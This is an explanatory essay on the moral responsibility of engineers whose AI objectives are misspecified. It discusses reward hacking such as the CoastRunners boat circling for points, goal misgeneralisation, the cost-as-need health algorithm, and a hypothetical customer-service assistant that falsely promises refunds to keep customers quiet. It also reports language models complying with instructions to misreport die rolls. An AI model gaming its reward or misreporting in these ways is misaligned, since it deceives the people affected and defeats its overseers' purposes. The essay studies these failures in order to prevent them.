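# The ethical responsibilities of engineers and teams who build AI systems with objectives that may be wrong

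## What a misspecified objective is, and what being responsible means

Engineers who build an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually give it an objective, a description in code or words of what it should achieve. The objective often leaves out or distorts part of what they wanted. The system may then pursue it competently and still produce a result that nobody intended, sometimes one that harms other people. The ethics of building such systems concerns what engineers and their teams owe to others when they choose an objective and when they test, release and repair the system, and who must answer for bad outcomes.

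### The boat that did not finish the race

The standard example is an experiment with the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route and none directly for moving around the course. The OpenAI team used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program (the agent) acts by trial and error while training adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race.

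The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared, instead of completing the course. The boat kept catching fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

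The agent's objective was a high score. Its reward function, the rule that scores what a learning system does, was the game's own rule for awarding points. The points were a proxy for racing, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. The stated objective was misspecified because it differed from what its makers wanted, so that pursuing it well produced a bad result.

DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, treats the points in CoastRunners as a case of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal because a single reward at the end is hard to learn from. Shaping can change which strategy earns the most, unless the small rewards are "potential-based", meaning that each one equals the change in some fixed measure of the agent's state, such as its distance along the course. Ignoring the discounting of later rewards, a boat that circles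 back to its starting point would then gain and lose equal amounts, so circling would earn nothing. CoastRunners instead rewards the boat every time it hits a target, and three targets that keep reappearing turned out to be worth more than the rest of the course.

According to OpenAI, designers often cannot capture exactly what they want an agent to do, so they fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". These proxies often work, but problems start when a system pushes the measured quantity very high. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. A robot that cleans more ordinarily uses more bleach, so a designer might reward it for using bleach, and the robot might then pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people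 make it a target.

Amodei and colleagues call such behaviour reward hacking, which is scoring highly on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Applying the label requires a judgement about purpose, and some researchers want a firmer definition. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) starts with the boat and remarks that people more or less know reward hacking when they see it. He proposes that a system hacks its reward when pursuing a proxy from within one range of behaviour makes it do worse at the true objective outside that range. For CoastRunners, the range would presumably be ordinary racing, which excludes the lagoon and in which boats that hit more targets also tend to get further round the course.

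A negative side effect is a different failure, in which the system does the task but causes damage on the way because the objective leaves out other things people care about. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and so knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but it is probably not feasible to add one for everything a robot might damage, such as electrical sockets and walls. The boat's collisions are close to being side effects, since the agent outscored human players despite them.

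### A right objective that the system learned wrongly

The boat's objective was wrong, but a system can also go wrong when its objective is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, which is what the researchers wanted. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally went past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, because going right had always led to the coin during training.

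In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but behaves as though it had a goal that its designers did not intend, even though the feedback in training was correct (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). One of the paper's agents had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and it learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and accumulated more and more negative reward, although it could observe the reward. An agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the trained agent's competence made the result worse.

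The reward a system collects helps distinguish a wrong objective from a correct one that the system learned badly. The boat scored better than people did, but its makers were dissatisfied, so the scoring was wrong. The CoinRun agent scored badly under a rule its makers endorsed, so the fault lay in what the agent had learned. Real cases may involve both faults. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can state a goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalise badly from it.

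Whether the objective was wrong affects what a critic can fairly ask of the team. Somebody chose the wrong objective, and colleagues could have read and questioned it before training began. In the racing game, a critic can ask why the team rewarded points and whether anyone considered how a player might collect them without racing. If the objective is right, reading it won't reveal the problem, so the critic has to ask which situations the team included in training and what tests it ran afterwards. A correct reward function is therefore not a defence by itself. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, which is an easy precaution once someone has thought of it. Other failures are harder to fix. They also trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the upper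 right corner. When they spread the cheese over a wider area in training, the agent kept using location as its guide until that area was quite large.

People also disagree about how harshly to judge whoever wrote a wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues resist treating each case as an individual designer's lapse of competence. They suggest that wrong objectives come from general causes that make the right choice hard for anybody. For example, a system can often observe only part of what its makers care about. This is a reason to judge the designer less harshly, but once the causes are known, designers can expect such failures, which makes the failures harder to excuse. Their paper appeared in June 2016, six months before the account of the boat, and Dario Amodei was an author of both.

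### Misspecified relative to what?

An objective is misspecified relative to some standard, and there are several possible standards. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six things that designers might try to align an AI system with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

The boat's makers asked it to score points and it did, so it did nothing wrong by the standard of its instructions. Deng and Rivera, in *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Systems with Human Intent*, slides for a Stanford computer science course, describe the agent as "doing exactly what it was told". Gabriel compares this literalism to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. Researchers broadly agree that they do not want systems to be this literal, so they look to what the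 person giving the instruction intended. The boat's objective plainly fails by that standard.

Intentions can be faulty too. A person may be misinformed or may intend harm, and a system that understands the intention perfectly will then carry out a bad plan. One response is to align the system with revealed preferences, the preferences people show through their behaviour. Gabriel objects that people choose things that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction, and that they have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Gabriel adds that people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little. Preferences are also technically hard to infer, since many different reward functions fit the same observed behaviour, and everyday behaviour is weak evidence of what people would want in an emergency.

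Informed preferences are what a person would want if rational and well informed. They remove many mistakes, but Gabriel notes, following David Hume, that a rational and fully informed person can still want to hurt somebody. A system that served people's objective interests would not help them harm themselves, but stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. Gabriel therefore turns to moral values, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. He prefers this option, in the form of principles that let people direct the system within limits. He admits that it leaves open the hard questions of which values to use and who has the right to pick them.

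An objective can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a video company wants its audience's attention and has its recommendation system maximise viewing time. The objective matches both the company's instruction and its intention. But it may be far from what viewers would want on reflection, and it may be even worse for people who never use the service but live with the misinformation it helps to spread.

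In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and Keeling (2024) describe alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI assistant, its user, its developer and society. They argue that an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, as when a developer profits from manipulating users or a user gets help that harms everyone else. They also count failures that benefit nobody, such as a breakdown that injures the user. An engineer who answers a complaint with "the system did what we intended" has therefore compared the system's behaviour only with the developer's intentions, when the complaint may also concern its effects on users or society.

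### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" also needs defining. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, analyse the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where the actor can be an individual, an institution such as a company or regulator, or an AI system. They distinguish four senses of being responsible, adapting a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

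*Causal responsibility* means that the actor was a cause of the occurrence, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. OpenAI's designers easily meet this test, because without their decision to use the score as the reward, the remaining conditions would not have sent the boat in circles. The people who laid out the game's targets were also a cause, and so was the agent.

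*Role-responsibility* covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can have tasks but no duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. When a person is given a task or duty, they ask whether the assignment is clear, suits the context, is achievable with the support available, and leaves the person free to meet other duties. A manager fails the last test by requiring an engineer to deliver on time when that means delivering something unsafe. The boat's designers were testing learning systems on racing games, so choosing a reward that measured racing was part of their job.

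*Legal liability* exposes an actor to punishment or to paying compensation, and on this scheme it arises only once a harm has occurred. Negligence, the main ground for civil claims for compensation in common-law countries, requires that the actor breached a duty of care owed to the claimant and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Nobody had a claim over CoastRunners because nobody was harmed.

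*Moral responsibility* comes in two degrees. Something is *attributable* to people if they brought it about voluntarily, so that others can reasonably ask for their reasons. They are *accountable* for it if they deserve resentment, blame or a demand for an apology, which also requires that they fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that others can expect. The decision to reward points is attributable to OpenAI's designers, and the company explained it in print. It is hard to see what they would be accountable for, because the agent raced only inside a game and OpenAI published the failure.

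The answers would be different for a real vessel. Porter and colleagues discuss a fictitious case in which a crewless ship under AI control collides with a crewed one and someone dies. If a reward function like the boat's led to such a collision, its designers would be a cause in the same sense as OpenAI's designers were. But because someone had died, courts and relatives would want to know what duties the designers had and whether they had met them.

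Being a cause is necessary for liability and for moral attributability, but it is not enough for either. Holding the relevant duty is also not enough for liability or moral accountability. Accident investigators can lose sight of this. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has advised investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry about blame can go too far and hinder learning from what happened.

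The four senses also differ in whether they concern the past or the future. *Backward-looking responsibility* means being answerable for something that has happened, including being praised or blamed for it. Liability and moral responsibility are both of this kind. *Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to make sure something happens or to prevent it, and role-responsibility consists mostly of such duties. These duties do not depend on anyone being found at fault. Once the circling was discovered, whoever looked after OpenAI's set of test games had reason to change the reward or drop CoastRunners, whether or not anyone had been careless.

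### Control and knowledge

Backward-looking moral responsibility depends on two conditions that come up in nearly every dispute about AI and blame. The *control condition* requires that a person had enough control over an outcome to deserve blame for it. The *knowledge condition* requires that they knew, or should have known, that the outcome could follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that each condition is necessary and that the two together are sufficient. The same encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists the conditions as a causal connection, knowledge of the possible consequences and free choice, and adds that computing complicates all three.

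On one standard account, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, having control means having been able to do otherwise. OpenAI's designers had that control over the reward, because they chose it and had alternatives. OpenAI itself thought that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's runs might have prevented the circling. The designers had at most indirect control over the circling itself, since they did not steer the boat and none of them chose the lagoon. Porter and colleagues mark an AI system's outputs with an asterisk, as "decisions\*" and "actions\*", to distinguish them from the human decisions behind them. In this notation, the circling was an action\* of the agent, and the choice of reward was a human decision behind it.

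Knowledge is the harder condition to judge. The designers did not foresee what happened in the lagoon because they assumed that the score would reflect the race. Yet published work had already described the general danger of rewards that a system can game. If they should have checked, theirs was culpable ignorance, meaning ignorance for which they can fairly be blamed. This question matters little in a harmless experiment, but it matters more when a system learns harmful behaviour that its makers could neither control nor have foreseen. Some philosophers conclude that no human then meets the conditions for blame, and they call this a responsibility gap. Others dispute that such gaps exist.

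## Choosing the objective and justifying the choice

When an objective uses a proxy, someone has decided that the proxy is close enough to what matters, and others can ask why. A proper answer explains why the two should rise and fall together and identifies the people for whom they might not. It also explains what else the team could have measured and why it chose not to.

### Health spending in place of medical need

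American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex health needs and give them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used program of this kind. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, *dissecting algorithmic bias*, the program reached 70 million patients a year in the United States. It was meant to find people who were going to get sick, and it used their future health care costs as the measure of sickness. The program gave each patient a risk score and screened out those with low scores, and the patients with the highest scores got the extra help.

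The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients at each score, for instance by the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them, and the program treated low spending as a sign of good health.

Two people with the same illnesses may cost $10,000 and $7,000 a year to treat because the second sees doctors less often. A program that ranks need by predicted cost will rank the second person as less in need, even if its predictions are perfect. Better spending data would not help, because the mistake is using cost to measure need.

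*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A new target would not automatically achieve this. The obvious alternative to predicting cost is predicting illness. A count of chronic conditions is a better proxy, but it depends on diagnoses and may miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. A team that switches to it would have to repeat the comparison between groups.

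Choosing cost was understandable at the outset, because health systems record it for nearly everyone in a single unit and sick people's care tends to cost more. A health system that only wanted to plan its budget could reasonably predict cost for its own sake. But the developers of this program wanted to direct help to the sick, and unequal access to health care in the United States was well known. A hospital could also have found the problem without knowing how the program worked, by comparing its scores with patients' medical records. The choice became hard to defend once millions of patients depended on the program and no one had made that comparison.

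### What happens to the things an objective omits

The health program used a poor measure of the right thing. Other objectives leave out something valuable, often because it is hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of when pursuing such an incomplete objective leaves a person worse off than before.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each thing the person values. The person's utility, a score for how good the state is, goes up whenever any of these numbers does. Resources are limited, so some combinations of numbers are impossible. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the numbers. The robot then changes the world step by step, raising the proxy as high as it can.

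Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a constraint that represents limited user attention and screen space. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

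Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so that utility is 16. If the system shifts attention evenly towards revenue and engagement, utility rises at first and reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. The proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The proxy has then risen from 2 to about 14, while utility has dropped to about 14, which is lower than at the start.

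As long as something the proxy omits is above its minimum, the system can reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes. The proxy has therefore not yet reached its maximum. If the process settles, it does so with everything the proxy omits at its lowest possible level.

Their main theorem shows that the damage can be unlimited if, loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This condition tends to hold when having more of something makes each further increase matter less or take more resources. If it holds and a neglected thing can fall low enough, every incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, whichever algorithm the robot uses. In the recommendation example, the loss stops at a modest size because, under that formula, pushing diversity below zero would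 use up resources instead of freeing them.

The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and a real system may never come close to it. A recommendation system runs for a finite time, its engineers retrain it, and dissatisfied users leave. In the example, optimisation made things better at first, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long such improvement lasts. The model also has only one person with one fixed set of wants, so it can't be used to settle conflicts between people. And it assumes that resources are tight enough for every lasting gain to require a loss elsewhere, whereas in practice improving one thing can also improve another that was neglected, as when making a car more reliable also makes it safer. The theorem does undermine the defence that a team put the most important things into the objective and could safely ignore the rest.

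Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps constant everything the proxy leaves out, so the person can choose a proxy whose gains are all real gains. But it is difficult to make a system preserve many things that nobody has told it about. In the second, the person keeps changing the proxy so that it always names the things that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot might waste resources, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. A team that cannot list everything it values therefore has a reason to decide, before the system first runs, who will revise the objective and how often.

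### How many crashes a reward function accepts

Engineers can also examine an objective before they train anything on it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for reward functions and applies them to published research on self-driving cars. Two of the checks use only arithmetic to compare a trip that reaches its destination, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked.

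Suppose a designer gives a self-driving car one point per kilometre and deducts 100 points for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, finishing earns 10 points, a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked earns nothing. The crash ranks below staying parked, as almost anyone would want. On a 300-kilometre trip, however, a crash halfway earns 150 − 100 = 50 points, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked.

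The other check is to calculate how high the risk of a crash can be before parking earns more reward than driving. Let p be the probability that the 10-kilometre trip succeeds. Driving and staying parked earn the same reward on average when 10p − 95(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 95/105, or about 90 per cent. At that probability, there are 9.5 successful trips for every crash. Those trips cover 95 kilometres and the failed one covers 5, so the break-even rate is one collision per 100 kilometres. Any car that crashes less often than that earns more reward by driving than by parking.

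A person who drove 15,000 kilometres a year at this rate would crash 150 times a year, or about three times a week. The penalty has to grow in proportion to the safety the designer wants. A designer who would rather keep the car parked than let it crash more than once in 500,000 kilometres needs a penalty of 500,000 points.

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely, nine of which gave enough information for these calculations. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the trip that ended in a crash above staying parked. For a human comparison, the researchers estimated the crash rate of legally drunk US drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers.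 One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, so real-world standards do not apply to it.

The designers of these rewards can reasonably reply that they never meant the penalty as a statement about acceptable risk. A car that has barely begun to learn crashes constantly. If the penalty for each crash is too large, the car learns to stay still and never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can set the true penalty at the level real roads require, begin training with a smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the driving improves. This keeps the number chosen for convenience separate from the one based on a judgement about safety. They also say they do not want to condemn the papers, which they consider excellent in many respects. A low penalty in a research prototype endangers nobody, but a team that used the same number in a car for public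 roads would have made a decision about other people's safety without noticing it.

### Adjusting the reward until the agent behaves

Many designers arrive at such numbers by trial and error. They write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, edit the reward and repeat until they are satisfied. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

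Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts a deliberately simple task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 time steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The experts tried to train the best agent they could by choosing a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst, a learning algorithm, and the algorithm's settings.

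Of these experts, 53 per cent wrote reward functions for which the strategy earning the most reward differed from the one they intended. The researchers trace some of these errors to the experts' tendency to mistake a reward for a grade of each situation, so that being "hungry but not thirsty" deserved a better grade than being both hungry and thirsty. But a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. If the grade for "hungry but not thirsty" is nearly as high as the grade for being neither, an agent can collect more in total by standing next to the water for the whole episode than by making the trip to eat.

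In addition, 68 per cent of the experts had overfitted their reward functions by tuning them to one particular algorithm or group of settings. Such a reward can do very well in the designer's own tests and badly after a change of algorithm. Designers who work by trial and error will naturally defend a reward by saying that it worked when they tested it, but that defence covers only the conditions of the test. The experiment used a toy problem with an agreed measure of success, so it cannot show how often such errors would survive the longer review that a commercial product may get. But hospitals and roads have no agreed measure, which makes the errors harder to spot.

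These findings are in some tension with the advice to keep revising an incomplete objective. Knox and colleagues resolve most of it by distinguishing between reasons for a revision. They accept changes to temporary rewards that only help the agent learn, provided the designer keeps those rewards separate from the true reward. They also accept changes to the true reward when the designer has learned something from the agent's behaviour about what the task should reward. They object to changing the true reward merely because the agent then performs better. An outsider can tell these cases apart only if the team records why it made each change, which is part of the idea behind Reward Reports, a proposed form of documentation for such systems.

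### Whose preferences count

The weights in a reward function also determine how much one person's interests count against another's. Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and local residents among the stakeholders in a self-driving car. A passenger who is late for work and a pedestrian at the kerb would probably choose different penalties for a near miss. Driving customs vary between regions, so different cities may need different reward functions.

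Even one passenger is hard to represent fairly. A designer might measure progress as the proportion of the route covered. By this measure, a service that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second service.

They suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer does not have to invent weights. Public bodies already do this for some risks. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, a figure for weighing small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. Using money for every outcome makes the trade-offs visible and lets outsiders compare them with other public decisions. But for many outcomes, the price would depend on what people are willing to pay, and people with little money can pay little however much they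 care. The health program went wrong in a similar way when it used spending to measure need.

Another approach is to ask the people concerned. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers practitioners a metric for checking a reward function against a stakeholder's preferences, but warns that the metric can mislead if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe. The designer also has to decide which stakeholders to ask.

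Some evidence suggests that developers' own preferences often prevail. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) took 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. They used the language model GPT-5 to select the workplace incidents and match them to job tasks, which left 214. They also asked 202 workers and 197 developers how an AI system ought to perform these tasks, using twelve pairs of opposed traits such as "imaginative" and "practical". They then used GPT-5 to judge from the news reports whether each system had shown a trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would have happened without that trait.

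By this method, 179 of the 214 incidents stemmed from a mismatch between the system's traits and what workers wanted. In the legal sector, for example, workers wanted practical systems and got imaginative ones that invented court cases. The researchers attributed 74 per cent of the mismatched tasks to developers, although their counts (293 of 378) give 77.5 per cent. Developers valued speed and simplicity more than workers did. In one incident, Amazon's Flex delivery service used software that dismissed drivers based largely on punctuality and penalised them for traffic and bad weather. The human resources workers surveyed had wanted explainable systems for this type of task.

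The developers in the survey stood in for the people who had built the systems. The researchers could see the builders' actual decisions only occasionally, through quotations in the press. Attributing a task to developers therefore means that the surveyed developers preferred a trait that workers did not want. These percentages do not show that the builders of that system chose the trait, let alone that they were to blame.

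The judgements about causes also came from a language model's classification of news stories. Two researchers checked samples of 100 incidents and agreed closely with how the model interpreted the stories, but the stories themselves may not give the true cause. The researchers acknowledge that the database over-represents newsworthy and American cases. The most common mismatch, in 59 per cent of the mismatched tasks, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one, and almost any mistake can count as a lack of precision. The study also left out systems that caused no incident, so it cannot show whether mismatched systems fail more often than others. It does support the more modest claim that developers and workers often want different things from the same system, which is reason enough for a team to consult workers before it settles on an objective.

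### When the goal is left vague

People can also avoid spelling out an objective by giving a system a broad goal and letting it find the means. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the person giving the goal. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one to six cents per roll, depending on the number reported, so they could gain by overstating it.

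About 95 per cent of participants who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. Of those who had to write explicit rules stating which number to report for each roll, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. Of those who picked a set of examples for the program to learn from, about 50 per cent chose the honest set. The last group turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

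Part of the drop may come from how the researchers counted. Only one of the seven settings on the dial counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been "honest" about 14 per cent of the time. However, the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported numbers instead. The participants were members of the American public playing for small sums, so the percentages are weak evidence of how professional engineers would behave when more is at stake.

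The researchers argue that a broad goal makes cheating morally easier because people can profit from a lie without having told it or asked for it. They cite cases outside the laboratory, such as ride-sharing software that was set to maximise profit and prompted drivers to relocate to create artificial surge prices.

In later experiments participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the figure for explicit rules. Letting people choose their own words was evidently not enough to produce the effect of the dial. When the instructions called for outright cheating and the researchers added no warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98 per cent of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79 per cent, whereas about half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by obeying. Newer models have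 since replaced these four, so the rates may have changed. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about honesty worked less well on most of the models.

Other experiments on delegation are more reassuring. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people who dealt with a language model treated others no worse when someone had chosen to delegate to it than when it had been assigned at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a benefit from delegation in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Neither result contradicts the die-roll experiments, which raise a concern about delegating through a goal that hides the dishonest step.

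Leaving a goal vague is not always a fault. Nobody can list everything of value in advance, and an instruction that leaves room for judgement may produce better results than a rigid rule written by someone who did not foresee the circumstances. For example, a manager does nothing wrong by asking a trusted colleague to "sort out the schedule".

The die-roll experiment differs from this. Misreporting was the only way to earn more than an accurate report would bring, so participants who chose "maximize profit" could work out that the program would misreport, even though they did not have to say so. Their vagueness therefore does not excuse them under the knowledge condition. Vagueness is a fault when the person giving the goal can foresee that the easiest way to reach it is wrong, and neither forbids that way nor checks whether the system takes it.

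The engineers who design the controls also share this responsibility. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy for users to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their instructions, and suggest always letting people do the task themselves. The same reasoning applies when engineers or their managers write the goal. A product manager who tells an AI agent to raise revenue, knowing that hidden fees are the quickest way to do it, can rule them out in one sentence.

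## What a careful team must foresee and test

A team can have good reasons for its objective and still be surprised by what the system does. Suppose an electricity company trains an AI assistant to answer customers' messages. The engineer in charge wants it to solve their problems, so she gives it one point whenever a customer does not write again within seven days. She never looks for ways the assistant could earn that point without solving the problem. After release, the assistant starts telling customers that a refund will arrive in ten days, although it has arranged none. By the time they complain, the assistant has earned its point, and some have missed other payments because they were counting on the refund.

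The engineer did not know that her reward function would encourage false promises. Whether her ignorance excuses her depends on whether she should have known, and philosophers disagree about what "should have known" requires.

### Two accounts of culpable ignorance

In *Mind the Gap*, a paper on the responsibilities of computing professionals, Goetze (2022) describes two rival views on when people are to blame for a wrong they did in ignorance. Michael Zimmerman holds that they are to blame only if the ignorance came from an earlier wrong they did knowingly. George Sher holds that they can be to blame without ever having been aware of acting wrongly.

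In Zimmerman's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, ignorance normally excuses, so the engineer is to blame for the false promises only if she is to blame for not knowing that her reward encouraged them. Nobody can simply decide what to believe, so blame for ignorance depends on something the person did or failed to do earlier, such as skipping the search for exploits. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act" because it leaves the person in the dark. But the engineer is to blame for skipping the search only if she knew that skipping it was wrong. If she did not, the critic has to look for a still earlier act. The regress ends only where someone did wrong while believing, at that moment, that it was wrong all things considered.

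On this view, the engineer is to blame if she thought "I really ought to test this" and went home instead, but probably not if the thought never occurred to her. Gideon Rosen, who defends a version of the argument, extends it to people who know an act is morally wrong but believe that self-interest sometimes outweighs morality. They too act from a kind of ignorance, so an engineer who sincerely thought her bonus mattered more than the customers might also have an excuse.

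Zimmerman accepts that this makes much everyday blame mistaken. He calls his view "pretty radical", as Robichaud (2025) notes in a review of Zimmerman's book *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*. The case for it rests on fairness. Neil Levy argues that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could decide on by reasoning from the considerations they believe they have. An engineer who has no idea that rewards can go wrong sees no reason to spend a week looking for exploits.

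Sher starts from cases in which such an excuse seems wrong. In one, a ferry pilot daydreams about his girlfriend and runs onto submerged rocks that are marked on the charts. He was not aware of doing anything wrong, yet most people would hold him responsible. According to a review of his book *Who Knew?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sher holds that a person who unknowingly acts wrongly is responsible if she had evidence that the act was wrong, her failure to recognise this fell below a standard that applied to her, and her own attitudes, dispositions and traits caused the failure. The standard covers what she could notice and needed to notice to meet her moral duties.

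The engineer plausibly meets these conditions. Published accounts of gamed rewards were available to her, and she was able to understand them. She could not protect customers without asking whether her own reward had the same weakness. If she overlooked that weakness because she is an optimist who likes quick results, the oversight came from her own character, and Sher does not require the trait to be a fault.

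Critics such as Levy and Angela Smith reply that this connection is merely causal. They think blame requires a fault such as caring too little about someone or judging something badly, and an oversight can come from the ordinary workings of a person's mind without showing any such fault. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also worries that "responsible" is ambiguous here. Whether the pilot should lose his credentials and how the accident should affect his friendships are different questions. Likewise, the company can decide that the engineer should not design the next reward alone, without settling whether she deserves resentment.

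Some philosophers look for a position between the two. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who suspects an act might be wrong and goes ahead can be to blame without believing that it is wrong. More engineers are probably in this position than are completely unaware of a problem. Guerrero's view also suggests an easy precaution, which is to have the team write down, before training starts, how the reward could rise while customers became worse off. Its members can then hardly skip the search without realising that they are taking a risk. If they skip it anyway, they are to blame on Guerrero's view and on Sher's, and quite possibly on Zimmerman's as well.

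The duty to inform oneself before acting is less controversial than these claims about blame. Rosen accepts that people have this duty and denies only that everyone who neglects it is to blame.

### Foreseeing a kind of failure

The engineer may object that nobody could have predicted the ten-day refund. How much this helps her depends on how precisely she had to foresee the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. Some philosophers think John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed she might break an arm. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might be hurt.

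Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, showed how much responsibility can depend on what a person could foresee. In one of his examples, a teenager named Jeff makes himself into a jerk because jerks seem popular, and years later he is rude to employees while dismissing them. People blame the adult for a character he chose as a boy, but the boy could not have foreseen the dismissals. Vargas concludes that we must stop tracing blame to earlier choices, refine the knowledge condition for responsibility, or accept that we are responsible less often than we think. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, reply that the boy could foresee treating people badly, and that this fairly describes what he later did. *More Trouble with Tracing* grants that the reply may work against Vargas's own examples, but finds further difficulties for tracing.

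The general description is the useful one for reward design. The engineer could have predicted that an assistant rewarded for customers' silence might find ways to keep them quiet without helping them, even though she could not have predicted the wording of the refund messages. Customers go silent for many reasons, and her reward scored them all the same. If she had searched for such ways, she would probably have found the refund trick or something close to it.

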